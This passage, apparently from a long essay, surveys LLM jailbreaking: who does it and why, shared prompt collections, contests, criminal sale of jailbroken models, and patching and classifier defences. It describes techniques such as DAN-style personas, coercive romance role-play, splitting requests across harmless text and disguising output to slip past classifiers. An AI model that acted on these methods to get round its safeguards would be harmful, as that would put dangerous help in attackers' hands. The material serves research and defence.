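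Some had more practical motives. A few already worked on professional red teams, and one hobbyist said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Attention was a reward too. One participant got ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

### The people the interviews missed

None of the participants admitted to wanting to hurt anyone or break the law. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. A bigger problem is that they looked for people who published their jailbreaks, and someone using one to write scam e-mails has good reason not to publish it. They also define red teaming as non-malicious, so a criminal typing the same prompt would not count as a red teamer. The finding is therefore weak evidence about jailbreakers in general.

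Some people jailbreak language models for malicious or commercial purposes. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial tool, based on jailbroken Claude models, for attacking computer systems. In April 2023, Fortune quoted an observer who saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" but thought less playful uses could follow.

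The interviews also missed ordinary users who occasionally jailbreak a chatbot. In the 2025 survey, 129 people said they had done it to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 121 for entertainment, and 120 to get information it had refused to give. Inie and colleagues don't list that last motive among the main ones, perhaps because enthusiasts cared more about getting past the refusal than about the answer. One survey respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene.

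Professionals have become more visible since the interviews took place, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack its first safety classifiers. Most had jailbroken models before, and a fair number described themselves as full-time bounty hunters.

### How much skill it takes

*Don't Listen To Me* tested whether people without much experience could jailbreak a model. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT. They classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 5 out of 10 as novices, and the half who rated it 6 or more as experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Nobody saw an example of a jailbreak beforehand.

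Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, as did 11 of the experts, and the model refused them all. Many novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these failed too. Experts mostly adapted prompts they already knew, often reusing names such as DAN. They got detailed answers more often and succeeded in more ways, while some novices never succeeded.

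Many novices still succeeded, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. The researchers think this may be because the novices had fewer famous prompts in mind to copy. Some novices presented the request as a way of protecting people from harm, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. Letting participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference. Afterwards, 33 of the 92 said they were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated.

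The study shows that jailbreaking GPT-3.5 did not require technical training, but not that a novice could get dangerous expertise out of a well-defended model. Anyone can judge whether a fake news story is believable, but a novice who asked for help with a weapon might not know whether the answer was right. Participants also rated their own expertise, so some "experts" may only have been confident. The researchers then automated the work by having a model rewrite prompts that had failed. Of 766 such prompts, 729 then succeeded, which suggests that skill may matter even less if a program can do the rewriting.

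### Compared with earlier hackers

The hackers Levy described at MIT needed physical access to a computer and had to write code for it. iPhone jailbreaking also required rare skill, but only to find the flaws; millions of other people could use JailbreakMe without understanding it. Chatbot users can invent their own attacks. One participant in the Inie study set jailbreaking challenges for friends and family.

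The early jailbreakers had less need for handles than the phreaks, who were hiding from the telephone companies and the FBI. Nearly all the people thanked in the Inie paper appear under what look like ordinary names. Many had jobs in technology or research, where a clever jailbreak could help a career, and no one had yet faced a well-known prosecution for tricking a chatbot into writing offensive text.

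The humour of earlier hacking carried over to jailbreaking almost unchanged. Coleman's work on phreaks, hackers and trolls treats them as a lineage of people who enjoyed breaking rules and making a spectacle of it. Phreaks wore false noses to their convention. Jailbreakers shared the same taste for the absurd, posting screenshots of ridiculous things a chatbot had said. One participant compared the group chats to improvised comedy, with people building on each other's ideas. Some old slang also survived. In most rounds of the HackAPrompt contest, the goal was to make a model print "I have been PWNED".

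At MIT, credit went to whoever solved the problem first, and the iPhone hackers accused each other of stealing exploits. The people Inie and colleagues met, however, were careful not to claim other people's ideas. One interrupted to insist that most of the examples he had published were not his. Most estimated that an attack took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon, and it might stop working within a week, so there was less to fight over than with an iPhone exploit that had taken months and could be used only once.

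### Pliny the Liberator

The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter, has kept much more of the older hacker style, including the handle. The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius as it erupted. On 13 May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, Pliny posted a prompt on X for "liberating" it. In an interview with VentureBeat that month, Pliny claimed to have started only about nine months earlier and never to have jailbroken anything before. Pliny's style therefore came from hacker culture at large rather than from experience jailbreaking phones or consoles.

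Pliny gave several reasons for jailbreaking. One was temperament ("I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something"), and another was the pleasure of beating a company with far more money and staff. Pliny also wanted to show that content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors", to unlock harmless uses such as songs and medical analysis, and to promote "freedom of information". The last aim is close to a tenet of the hacker ethic, but Levy's hackers wanted information for people, while Pliny also wanted to take the "chains" off the AI itself, partly to make a future conflict between humans and sentient machines less likely.

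By December 2025 this had become something of a movement. The notes to a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, describe a Discord community of 40,000 members and a collective called BT6, which vetted its 28 members for skill and integrity. BT6 refuses work if it can't publish the data. Pliny declined to take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after demanding that the company open its data. The iPhone Dev Team also chose its members carefully, but did so to keep secrets.

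Critics object that anyone can use a published jailbreak, including people who want to do harm. VentureBeat raised this objection with Pliny and mentioned the fake images of Taylor Swift that people had made with a jailbroken Microsoft tool. Pliny replied that "offense is the best defense", since responsible red teaming finds dangerous flaws while there is still time to patch them. Pliny also asked whether the person prompting, the company or the model is responsible for such an image.

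The reply has some merit, because developers do learn from public jailbreaks, but it is hard to reconcile with Pliny's other claims. In the same interview, Pliny said that no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks. If so, publishing them helps attackers more than it helps developers. The podcast notes call guardrails "security theater" that does nothing for real safety. Yet Pliny told VentureBeat that models with strict content filters were among the hardest to break, and Anthropic's tests of its classifiers also suggest that filters make jailbreaking harder. A filter that stops most people has some value even if it never stops Pliny. The stronger part of the argument is that safety should not depend on the model alone, a view shared by many people who defend agents against prompt injection.

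### Jailbreaking as coercive control

A different criticism concerns how jailbreakers treat the model. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue that some jailbreaks reproduce the pattern of an abusive relationship. They draw on Evan Stark's book *Coercive Control*, which describes how abusers dominate a partner through threats, surveillance, isolation and endless rules, as well as violence. Ackles and Whitson, who have both experienced such control, sorted the tactics he describes into sixteen categories, twelve of which do not require a body.

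Ackles and Whitson's evidence is a close reading of ENI LIME, a popular jailbreak for Claude by a jailbreaker called Spiritual Spell. It has the model play a novelist who is in love with the user and terrified that he will leave. Her identity is defined by obeying him, he can read her private thoughts, and the prompt attributes any doubt she feels about a request to hostile outsiders. Ackles and Whitson find nine of the twelve categories in the text.

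They trace the weakness to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. They think this teaches models to seek approval, and that a prompt can use this tendency to bypass the safeguards by presenting refusal as losing somebody's love. Such jailbreaks, they write, "exploit the training's success", so more training in helpfulness would do little to prevent them. They suggest letting a model compare its values with those of its copies in other conversations, as friends can help someone see that a relationship is abusive, but they have not tested this.

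They reject the language of liberation, as did the LessWrong post that objected to the word "jailbreaking". ENI LIME only replaces one prescribed character with another that is not allowed to refuse. Interviews by Inie and colleagues support them on this point. The researchers observed that hobbyists often judged success by whether the model obeyed, and took their title, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, from this kind of talk. One participant spoke of wanting to "subjugate these agents", then asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark.

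A jailbreaker could answer that coercive control is wrong because it takes away a person's freedom, and that nobody has shown that a language model is a person. Ackles and Whitson deliberately avoid the question of consciousness and make no claim about any jailbreaker's intentions or character. But without a victim, only a resemblance between two texts remains, and a novelist can write an abuser's lines without abusing anyone. They offer no evidence that people who use such prompts treat other people worse. The jailbreaker could add that Anthropic also gave Claude a character, trained it to follow rules, and monitors what it writes, so several of the same categories might apply to the developer. A red teamer could say that real attackers will manipulate models this way, so somebody has to try it first.

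The evidence is also narrow. Many jailbreaks use code, translation or verse and involve no relationship. Spiritual Spell considers the romance essential to ENI LIME, but Ackles and Whitson did not test the prompt without it. *Don't Listen To Me* did test an older role-play prompt this way and found that deleting either the character's lack of morals or the ban on refusing cut its success rate by almost half, while changing the characters' names mattered much less. According to a footnote in *Blind Compliance*, Spiritual Spell's jailbreak for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 relies on forged policies instead. Spiritual Spell may therefore have used romance to get past a particular set of safeguards and dropped it when something else worked better.

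## How attacks are shared, collected and sold

Jailbreakers share prompts, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect them, much as earlier hackers shared programs and tips. People also write attacks for contests, and some sell them, usually as part of a service.

### Open sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic survey of jailbreak prompts. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 14 sources: three sections of Reddit, six Discord servers (group chats that people join by invitation), three prompt-collection websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

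These jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts posted and refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its jailbreaks soon targeted newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard instead of GPT-3.5. Because one person can have several accounts, fewer than 28 people may have been behind the long-running ones.

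The survey also reports 131 jailbreak "communities", its term for families of similar prompts. The researchers measured how many characters had to change to turn one prompt into another, then used a program to group the most similar prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the eleven larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. One of the larger families consisted of DAN and its close variants.

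Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and reworked the prompts that worked and dropped the rest, but their own tests only partly support this. They sampled 129 prompts from the small families, and 16 of these got GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden questions more than 95% of the time, so some very effective jailbreaks never became popular.

Until August 2023, most jailbreaks in the survey appeared on Reddit or Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites, especially FlowGPT, where users could upload a prompt and choose the model it was for. People began packaging prompts with models so that visitors could talk to a jailbroken chatbot without pasting in a prompt. JailbreakMe had similarly simplified iPhone jailbreaking.

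Some groups were less open. One family of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because its creators had asked others not to attract attention by posting it publicly. The iPhone Dev Team had also held back its discoveries, but Apple couldn't see an exploit the team kept to itself, whereas everyone who tried an "Anarchy" prompt on ChatGPT sent a copy to OpenAI.

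The researchers tested 55 shared prompts, five from each large family, on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow its models to answer. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. This average increase understates the effect on questions the model usually refused, because the test included requests for political campaign material, nearly all of which GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the share it answered from 5% to 52%, and the best prompt always worked. Although people had written the prompts for ChatGPT, the best ones also worked more than 90% of the time on models from Google and other developers.

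### Contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, hackers attack systems that the organisers have set up. They prove they got in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Organisers of AI contests borrowed this format because it gives every attack a clear test of success.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest early example of a competition to collect attacks. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote some 600,000 prompts for HackAPrompt, which offered $37,500 in prizes, or about six cents per prompt. Each of its ten challenges placed the competitor's text inside a fixed prompt for a task such as translation. Competitors had to make the model print an exact phrase or reveal a hidden key, and they could choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's FlanT5-XXL. They solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved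 the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

Prompts scored more if they were short, and twice as much if they worked on ChatGPT, the hardest of the three models. Length was counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In the organisers' example, a 500-token prompt that beat a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT earned:

2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points

These rules shaped which models competitors chose and how they wrote their prompts. Competitors used GPT-3 least, although it was the default model on the practice page and the organisers expected it to be the most popular. They preferred ChatGPT, which had the bonus, and FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize. ChatGPT tended to add unwanted words after the target phrase, which made an answer invalid, so one team padded its prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only the phrase. The contest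 penalised length, but by the arithmetic above, a ChatGPT prompt of almost 5,000 tokens still beat the shortest possible prompt on another model. The contest had largely created the problem that this trick solved, since a few extra words would hardly matter to someone seeking dangerous information.

The goal, making a model print "I have been PWNED", was a larger distortion. The organisers chose a harmless phrase so that a program could check the answers and nobody would produce anything dangerous. They argue that a competitor who can make a model print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it print something toxic. But developers don't train models to refuse to print that phrase, so competitors had to override only the instructions around their text, which is prompt injection, and not refusal training. HackAPrompt is therefore better evidence of whether users can override the instructions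 of an application such as a translation bot than of whether they can get weapons advice from a model.

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight organisations that supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Contestants each had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Judges accepted 2,702 (about 42%) of the 6,384 conversations that contestants submitted. The top three finishers, listed in the slides under handles such as "energy-ultracode", each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

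Many tasks had little to do with jailbreaking. One asked contestants to make a model get a sum wrong, and another to make it invent a place. The most popular task, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number. Only 191 conversations were spent on showing that a model treated a minority group differently from the majority. Contestants had 50 minutes and probably favoured tasks with an obvious finish, so the totals reflect the format more than which failures matter most.

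The results also can't be used to rank the eight systems. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the official report's summary, which says that some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others added extra layers of protection. The data did not identify which developer's system had produced each answer. The report's most useful finding was that successful attacks were hard to tell from ordinary prompting. Asking for a story and speaking with authority about a subject both worked. Someone who confidently states a mistaken belief might therefore trick a model into agreeing without meaning to.

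The organisers changed the format in 2024. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the 2023 event as a capture-the-flag game for finding "single examples of the model behaving poorly". It said such examples could show where to look but could not properly evaluate a model. In the new format, participants wrote reports on flaws in an open model called OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged these reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called this contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. It was also closer to software flaw reporting, which involves more than finding a single failure.

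### Turning attacks into data

Jailbreak prompts are also useful to people who want to prevent jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues put their collection on GitHub, and Schulhoff and colleagues published theirs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Developers can run these prompts against a new model to see which still work, or use them to train a model to refuse.

WildTeaming, a method that Liwei Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, uses logs of real chatbot conversations in which some users tried to jailbreak the model. A language model identifies the tactics they used, and the method combines several of them to disguise plain harmful requests in new ways. Developers can then train a model to refuse the disguised requests. The training data also includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers, because without them the model might learn to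 refuse every role-play or oddly worded question.

Earlier hackers' tools were also useful to defenders, but engineers learn mainly about one program from an exploit for it. Training on thousands of jailbreak prompts can help a model resist prompts that nobody has written yet, though how far this resistance generalises is uncertain. The data also ages. The HackAPrompt team warned that prompts may stop working as developers update their models, and had already found at least 6,000 that worked only some of the time.

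Publishing attacks could also help attackers. The HackAPrompt team argued that its dataset was safe because similar jailbreaks were already online and the ones it collected contained nothing harmful. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on the contest's harmless target phrase, which also made the contest less realistic. A collection of successful requests for weapons advice would better test a model's safeguards, but publishing it would be much harder to justify.

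In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the public in red-teaming exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". HackAPrompt's competitors knew they were entering a contest, and its sponsors included OpenAI, whose models they were attacking. Most got no money, but they had a game to play and a chance to learn, which people whose private chats end up in a training set may not get.

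### Selling exploits and selling access

Exploit brokers buy undisclosed flaws in phones and other products and resell them, often to governments. Some have published price lists, and attacks that take over a phone without any action by its owner were among the most expensive items. Such an attack takes rare skill to find, and it loses its value once the phone's maker learns about it.

Sellers of jailbroken AI, by contrast, mostly charge small monthly fees for a service, and some make little effort to keep the jailbreak secret. Mascellino reports that Trim, the Russian-speaking hacker who built an attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, posted a free tutorial on a forum on 31 March 2026 and returned on 21 June to advertise a product based on it. He had bought access to Claude for $4 from a reseller on the messaging app Telegram. The jailbreak was only one component of his tool, which combined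 Claude and a Chinese model, GLM-5, with 14 conventional programs for scanning websites. He offered free access to the first 50 testers.

Kriminal, a chatbot sold openly on the web, charges between $12.99 a month for about 200 messages and $99 for about 1,800. It is advertised to criminals as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", meaning that it doesn't just pass questions to another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concludes that Kriminal is almost exactly such a wrapper. The security company found xAI's Grok listed as the main model in the website's code, and the chatbot also named Grok when researchers asked what it ran on. It also revealed the jailbreak prompt that it adds to every request. The code lists Anthropic's Claude as well, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points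 out that the chatbot's answers did not confirm that it uses Claude, and that nobody has shown how Kriminal got access to it.

ThreatDown considers such a service hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. But Kriminal still depends on companies that don't want its business. If xAI closed its account, Kriminal would have to open another or find a different model. Al Gilbertson's customers didn't face this risk in 1971, because AT&T couldn't switch off the blue boxes in their homes.

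Other sellers avoid this dependence by running a model themselves. Luciferus appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026 for $35 to $75 a month, although its own website charged $22 to $47.14. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the seller claimed to have built the model, but researchers at Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, Luciferus wrote one, but they did not run it. A service like this has no outside provider to patch its jailbreak, so it may last longer than one built on ChatGPT or Claude.

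Some sellers don't offer a jailbreak at all. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to buyers who wanted a cheaper way to use them. The price of such a key doesn't measure how hard the model is to jailbreak, and neither does the price of Kriminal's subscription, much of which presumably pays for computing. Exploit brokers' prices are more informative, because a high offer for a phone flaw suggests that such flaws are scarce.

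### What criminals do with it

Advertisements show that people are selling these services, but not whether anyone finds them useful. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for evidence of use in CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They identified 97,895 discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

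They found much interest in "Dark AI", the forums' jailbroken or supposedly crime-trained chatbots, but no significant evidence that members used it successfully. Members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future or complained that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one well-known service eventually withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest in such products declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. By late 2024 they found this difficult too, because jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to older open models, which nobody could patch but were slower and less capable.

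The people who benefited from AI often needed no jailbreak. Experienced programmers used ordinary chatbots for ordinary code, and others mass-produced blogs, e-books and messages for romance scams. Beginners gained less, because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and ready-made criminal tools were already easy to find. When Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 2026, they found that Claude had become a common coding assistant on the forums, jailbreaks were growing more elaborate, and fraudsters had begun selling other members fake access to Claude. A smaller study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), based on more than 160 forum conversations over seven months, also found growing curiosity about AI.

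Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can get round safeguards, but that safeguards still create enough trouble and expense to hold back large-scale misuse. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports, however, that most of the attackers its researchers observed got the model to comply just by telling it they had permission. One attacker who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

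These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups. The Cambridge researchers studied public forums with many beginners, and skilled criminals may keep a working method to themselves. Cisco Talos studied people who were already using AI in attacks, so its cases leave out anyone who gave up. Safeguards could discourage most novices but do little to stop more determined attackers. The Cambridge researchers argue that if the tools had transformed hacking, guides and add-ons would have appeared for sale on the forums. This is a reasonable inference about widespread use, but it would miss a small group that didn't want to share its methods.

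### When the attack is a piece of text

JailbreakMe gave its users a finished tool that most of them couldn't have read or altered. Anyone who can read a jailbreak prompt can change it, which is how DAN acquired so many versions. But reading a prompt doesn't show why it works. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on shared prompts often debated whether the prompts worked at all. People also copy parts that may do little, such as the name DAN. In HackAPrompt, the word "please" was significantly less common in successful prompts than in others, although many people believe in being polite to chatbots.

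Text is also hard to keep exclusive. A broker can sell a phone exploit to a few customers with good reason to keep it secret, but any customer who sees a jailbreak prompt can post it publicly. This may be why Kriminal and Trim sell convenience and access. Developers can also collect posted prompts and use them to improve their safeguards.

Anyone can copy a prompt, but using the answer may take a good deal of skill. Someone who wants a rude poem is done once the model has written it. A beginner who gets a chatbot to write malicious code still has to make it run, find a victim and collect the money, and the forum discussions suggest that many never get the code to run.

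## Patching and the race between attackers and defenders

When the forum members' jailbreaks stopped working within a week, the cause was probably a patch. Unlike a phone patch, which replaces the software that contains a flaw, a model patch is any change to a hosted model or its safeguards that makes a known attack fail more often. It often leaves the underlying weakness in place.

### How Apple closed holes

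Programmers can precisely fix a buffer overflow, like the one behind the first JailbreakMe, by adding a check on the length of incoming data. Every overlong input then fails, whatever it contains. After such a fix, jailbreakers had to find another flaw or tell owners to go back to older software, an option Apple later blocked. Sophos pointed out that owners who had installed the update that blocked unc0ver's 2021 jailbreak could not downgrade. That jailbreak was the first big public one in nearly a year. The previous one, in May 2020, came only a week after a new version of iOS.

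Fixing flaws one at a time leaves the unreported ones open. Apple therefore also hardened the iPhone, making whole classes of mistake difficult to exploit. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes an always-on protection against memory errors, the class that includes buffer overflows. A programmer can still forget to check a length, but an attacker has more trouble using that mistake to take control of the phone. SecurityWeek quotes Apple as saying that attackers are left with "fragile chains where breaking just one step is often enough" to stop the whole attack. Apple based this assessment on its own tests against spyware from the previous three years.

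Apple has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what happened to public jailbreaks. Apple reports that the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones in the wild come from mercenary spyware. The exploit chains for this spyware cost millions of dollars to develop, and attackers use them against very few people. Someone who has such a chain can sell it or publish it as a free jailbreak, after which Apple will patch the holes. A higher price gives them more reason to sell. Cost may not be the whole explanation, since Apple also built in some of the features people once jailbroke their phones to get.

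### A flaw Apple could not patch

On 27 September 2019, a researcher called axi0mX released checkm8 (pronounced "checkmate"), an exploit for the iPhone's boot ROM, the read-only memory chip that holds the first code to run when the phone starts. Apple builds that code into the hardware during manufacture, so no software update can change it. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that the exploit affected hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and that nobody had publicly released one of this kind since 2010.

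Checkm8 was of limited use to criminals. According to Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, an attacker needed the phone in hand and had to run the exploit again every time the phone started. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) had to correct its first report, which had taken "permanent" to mean that the exploit altered the boot ROM, when only the flaw was permanent.

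Apple could remove the flaw only by making a different chip. SlashGear's *iOS checkm8 Exploit Promises Unpatchable Jailbreaks With Some Caveats* pointed out that Apple was already selling iPhones without the flaw, so the number of vulnerable phones would fall as people replaced them. The A12 and A13 chips that followed turned out to have a boot ROM flaw of their own. Paganini's *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (2026) reports that researchers at Paradigm Shift published a working exploit for it that June.

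### What a developer can change in a model

Apple had no way to deliver a repair for the specific flaw that checkm8 exploited. Companies that host models can change the product overnight, but they may have no single flaw to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak, and a "fix" can be any of several changes.

The developer can retrain the model to refuse the jailbreak and its variants. This changes the model itself, but it takes time and may make the model refuse harmless fiction too. Adding a rule to the system prompt takes minutes, but the rule is only more text in the model's input, so another prompt may override it. A broadly worded rule can also cause needless refusals in every conversation.

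Developers can also update the classifiers without changing the model. Anthropic can add a category of forbidden content to the written rules and train a new version of the classifier. Developers also choose the score at which a classifier blocks an exchange. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Many of these wrongful refusals affect chemists and chemistry students. When Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block chemical weapons information, wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Apple's repair of the image flaw had no comparable drawback, because ordinary pictures never overflowed the memory.

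Monitoring and account bans make attacking a model riskier without changing its answers. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them. But a mistaken ban harms an honest user more than a mistaken refusal does, and a banned attacker can buy access from a reseller, as the hacker Trim did.

Blocking one particular wording is the least effective kind of patch. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 interchangeable parts, such as a role for the model to play, a document with a gap to fill, or an encoding. They counted more than 100 million combinations, even with limits on which parts could go together. Providers patch prompts that circulate widely, so the researchers expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly and usually wrote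 new versions based on the same ideas.

A length check stops overlong inputs that nobody has thought of yet, because "too long" has an exact meaning. No equally exact test exists for dangerous requests in disguise.

### From personas to classifiers

People wrote and revised personas such as DAN by hand, but in 2023 researchers began publishing programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Such a program changes a prompt slightly, checks whether the model has come closer to complying, keeps the change if it has, and repeats. Some need access to the model's internal numbers, while others use only its replies. The result can be a string of characters that no person would have written, and it sometimes also works on other requests.

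Developers responded by adding classifiers around the model, and attackers then targeted the classifiers. Anthropic describes two kinds of attack that got past its 2025 system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to reassemble. In the other, the attacker had the model disguise its output, for instance by giving chemicals harmless-sounding names, so that a classifier checking only the output did not flag it. Anthropic's next version evaluated the output together with the input.

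Disguising requests also made the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this type. An attacker who got past the safeguards might therefore have received bad advice. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on this effect, citing later research in which the drop in performance disappeared as models became more capable.

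### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of a defence against jailbreaks. In its first trial, reported in early 2025, it gave outsiders ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got them all answered. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours, though the true figure could have been from 3,200 to 7,400.

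The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced answers so long that they gained points for length.

By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant got six of the ten answers. Anthropic used this in a rough model of a weapons project as a series of steps. If each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, and the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is:

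0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This assumes the attacker needs the model's help with every step. An attacker who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer. Willison made a related objection at the time, that a partial jailbreak would still have revealed "concerning gaps" in the protection.

The larger problem was that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. It showed that classifiers could resist people determined to break them, but no company would deploy one that refused so often. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. However, its low jailbreak rate was measured in automated tests, not against people trying to break it.

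In February 2025 Anthropic therefore invited the public to try. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two days of the week four people got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four $55,000 in total. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told people whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them as soon as it noticed a successful method.

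Anthropic's January 2026 paper compares four designs. It counts a flaw as "high-risk" if one attack gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
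| One classifier reading question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal numbers first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last design looks almost four times as secure as the first, but a single flaw is weak evidence. If it were only as secure as the first, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled. The drop in computation is much clearer, since the last design needs about a thirtieth as much as the first.

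Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. But Anthropic says in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Anthropic's trials compared its own systems. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same attacks, so the results could be compared directly. Timm and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining their 67 parts at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500. They tried these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, and then on half of another 24. Jailbreaks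 that passed both rounds were then tried on all 72 requests for that area, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal.

None of the 1,500 jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's worked, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search cost $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the researchers estimated that finding one this way, if any exists, would cost more than $14,000.

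These prices depend heavily on the method. The researchers also modelled an attacker who tests one jailbreak at a time and stops at the first that works:

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried × attempts per jailbreak

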